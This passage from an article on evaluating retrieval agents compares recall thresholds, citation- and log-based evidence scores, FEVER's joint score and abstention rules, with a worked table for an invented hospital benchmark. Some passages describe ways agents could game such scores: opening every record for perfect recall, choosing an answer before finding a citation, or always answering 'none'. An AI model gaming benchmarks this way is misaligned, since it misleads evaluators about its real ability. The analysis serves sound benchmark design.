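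DataTrace has the same weakness, because it accepts only one evidence path per task. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of 64 tasks, an agent could follow a single shortest route to the fault and still fall below the threshold. Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by listing several sufficient sets, as MemDerive does. Evaluators can also check the unlisted records behind correct answers before calling those answers lucky.

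A recall threshold can reward the wrong agent. On the potassium question, one agent might find only the 5.9 reading, which settles the answer, while another finds the other three readings and guesses "no".

| Records found | Recall of the full list | Passes at 0.5? | Recall of the minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.25 | no | 1 |
| 4.1, 4.8 and 5.0 | 0.75 | yes | 0 |

At this recall threshold, the agent that guessed passes and the agent with proof fails. No other recall threshold would separate them correctly, because the agent that guessed has the higher recall. Scoring by minimal sets does separate them correctly, because the 5.9 is a complete set on its own.

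Any threshold is still a choice, so researchers should report results at several. Kwok and colleagues varied theirs from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the fault types' order of difficulty stayed fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This doesn't show that the scores or the ranking of the models would stay the same.

Scores based on citations and scores based on retrieval logs miss different failures. The main retrieval score in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* compares the gold pages with the pages the agent cites in its final response. An agent can decide on "no" first and then look for a page to cite. This does the user no harm if the page proves the answer, but a page on the right topic may earn credit without proving anything. DataTrace uses a log of what the agent opened, which the agent can't add to after it has answered. However, an agent that opens everything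 gets perfect recall.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) combines the two checks. An answer counts only if the agent made valid software calls, retrieved every required record, cited at least one record and cited nothing it hadn't retrieved. Citations aren't always usable, though. Mem0 and LightMem, two of the memory systems in MemDerive, don't return event identifiers, so Gao and colleagues had to trace the systems' memories back to the original events. Errors in that tracing would affect the citation scores.

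Even a perfect log can't show that the agent used what it retrieved. Retrieval scores also depend heavily on what counts as "retrieved". In Li and colleagues' results, NEMORI's material covered all the evidence for 68.8% of questions, but all the original messages appeared word for word in the model's prompt for only 16.2%. For the rest, the model may have had to rely on a summary that left out the detail it needed.

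To test whether an answer depends on a record, researchers have to change or remove the record and see whether the answer changes, as in the paired charts described earlier. Kwok and colleagues tried this only in a small pilot, and they caution that their main score measures which objects an agent inspected, not whether its answer depended on them.

### A separate rule for empty questions

If a joint score requires no evidence for questions that have none, an agent can earn full credit on them by finding nothing. FEVER has this problem, because a "not enough info" label needs no supporting sentences and a third of the test claims have that label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a competition between 23 teams. The table compares four entries with a system that always answers "not enough info".

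| Entry | Evidence recall | Correct labels | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 70.91% | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| 16th place | 0.01% | 33.45% | 30.20% |
| 18th place | 86.07% | 33.33% | 28.67% |
| 22nd place | 12.08% | 57.32% | 22.89% |
| Always "not enough info" | 0% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

The 16th-placed entry found almost no evidence but beat the entry with the highest evidence recall. Eight of the 23 teams and the organisers' baseline scored below the constant answer. On the "supported" and "refuted" claims alone, the constant answer would have scored 0%.

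FEVER's joint score also limits evidence to five sentences per claim, according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). The score ignores precision, so without a limit a system could satisfy the evidence rule by returning every sentence it found.

In MemDerive, "none" is correct only if some event establishes that the list is complete, such as the travel record stating that Vera made no other trips. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". An agent that correctly answers "none" therefore has an event to cite. A hospital benchmark could also give agents records to cite by listing all of patient 204's medication orders from March as the gold records for "Was there a warfarin order in March?", even if none of them is for warfarin. If the patient had no medication orders that month, evaluators could instead check the log for a search of the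 right record type and dates.

Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring abstentions. *LayerRAG-Bench* counts every abstention as a failure in its main score, and part of the study separately measures cases that the agent resolved safely. Letting a judge model decide can be worse, because it may give a system credit for retrieving nothing. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports no scores from a judge model because the judge marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the system.

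### A worked results table

The invented benchmark of 500 hospital questions, all with gold records, can illustrate a full report. The no-evidence baseline comes from a question-only run, and precision and recall are averages over questions.

| Answer type | Questions | Base rate | No-evidence baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 250 | 56% "no" | 54% | 30% | 66% |
| Other two-option | 40 | 50% first option | 50% | 35% | 68% |
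| Number | 100 | – | 6% | 38% | 71% |
| Name or date | 75 | – | 1% | 40% | 72% |
| List | 35 | – | 0% | 44% | 66% |
| All | 500 | – | 32% | 34% | 68% |

The second table gives the answer scores. The joint score counts an answer only if it is correct and the agent retrieved every gold record. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, which show the uncertainty in each percentage.

| Answer type | Correctness | Zero-recall accuracy | Joint score |
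|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78% (72–82) | 36 of 70: 51% (40–63) | 55% (49–61) |
| Other two-option | 73% (57–84) | 5 of 10: 50% (24–76) | 50% (35–65) |
| Number | 59% (49–68) | 1 of 20: 5% (1–24) | 50% (40–60) |
| Name or date | 57% (46–68) | 0 of 15: 0% (0–20) | 49% (38–60) |
| List | 34% (21–51) | 0 of 5: 0% (0–43) | 29% (16–45) |
| All | 67% (63–71) | 42 of 120: 35% (27–44) | 51% (47–55) |

The agent appears to do better on yes/no questions than on number questions, but its lead shrinks from 19 points on correctness to 5 points on the joint score, where the intervals overlap heavily.

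When recall is zero, accuracy on yes/no questions is 51%, close to the no-evidence baseline of 54%, so guessing is enough to explain it. Ideally, the baseline would cover the same 70 questions. The result for lists is much less certain because it comes from only five questions. If many questions share a template, all these intervals are too narrow.

The joint score may be too strict. The agent answered 194 yes/no questions correctly. It had all the gold records for 138 of these, some for 20 and none for 36. If the partial evidence settled all 20, as the single 5.9 reading did, the joint score would be 158 ÷ 250, or 63%, instead of 55%. Reporting both figures shows how much the score depends on the evidence rule.

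Chance also affects the joint score. The agent had every gold record for 150 of the 250 yes/no questions. If it had flipped a coin on those 150, its joint score would have been about 30%, well below the 55% it achieved, so it was using the records.

Empty questions, whose correct answer is "none", go in a separate table. Suppose the benchmark has 60 of them, and the agent answers 48 correctly, or 80% (68–88). The log shows that it searched the right record type and dates for only 30 of those 48, so its joint score is 30 out of 60, or 50% (38–62). An agent that never searched and always answered "none" would answer all 60 correctly but have a joint score of zero.
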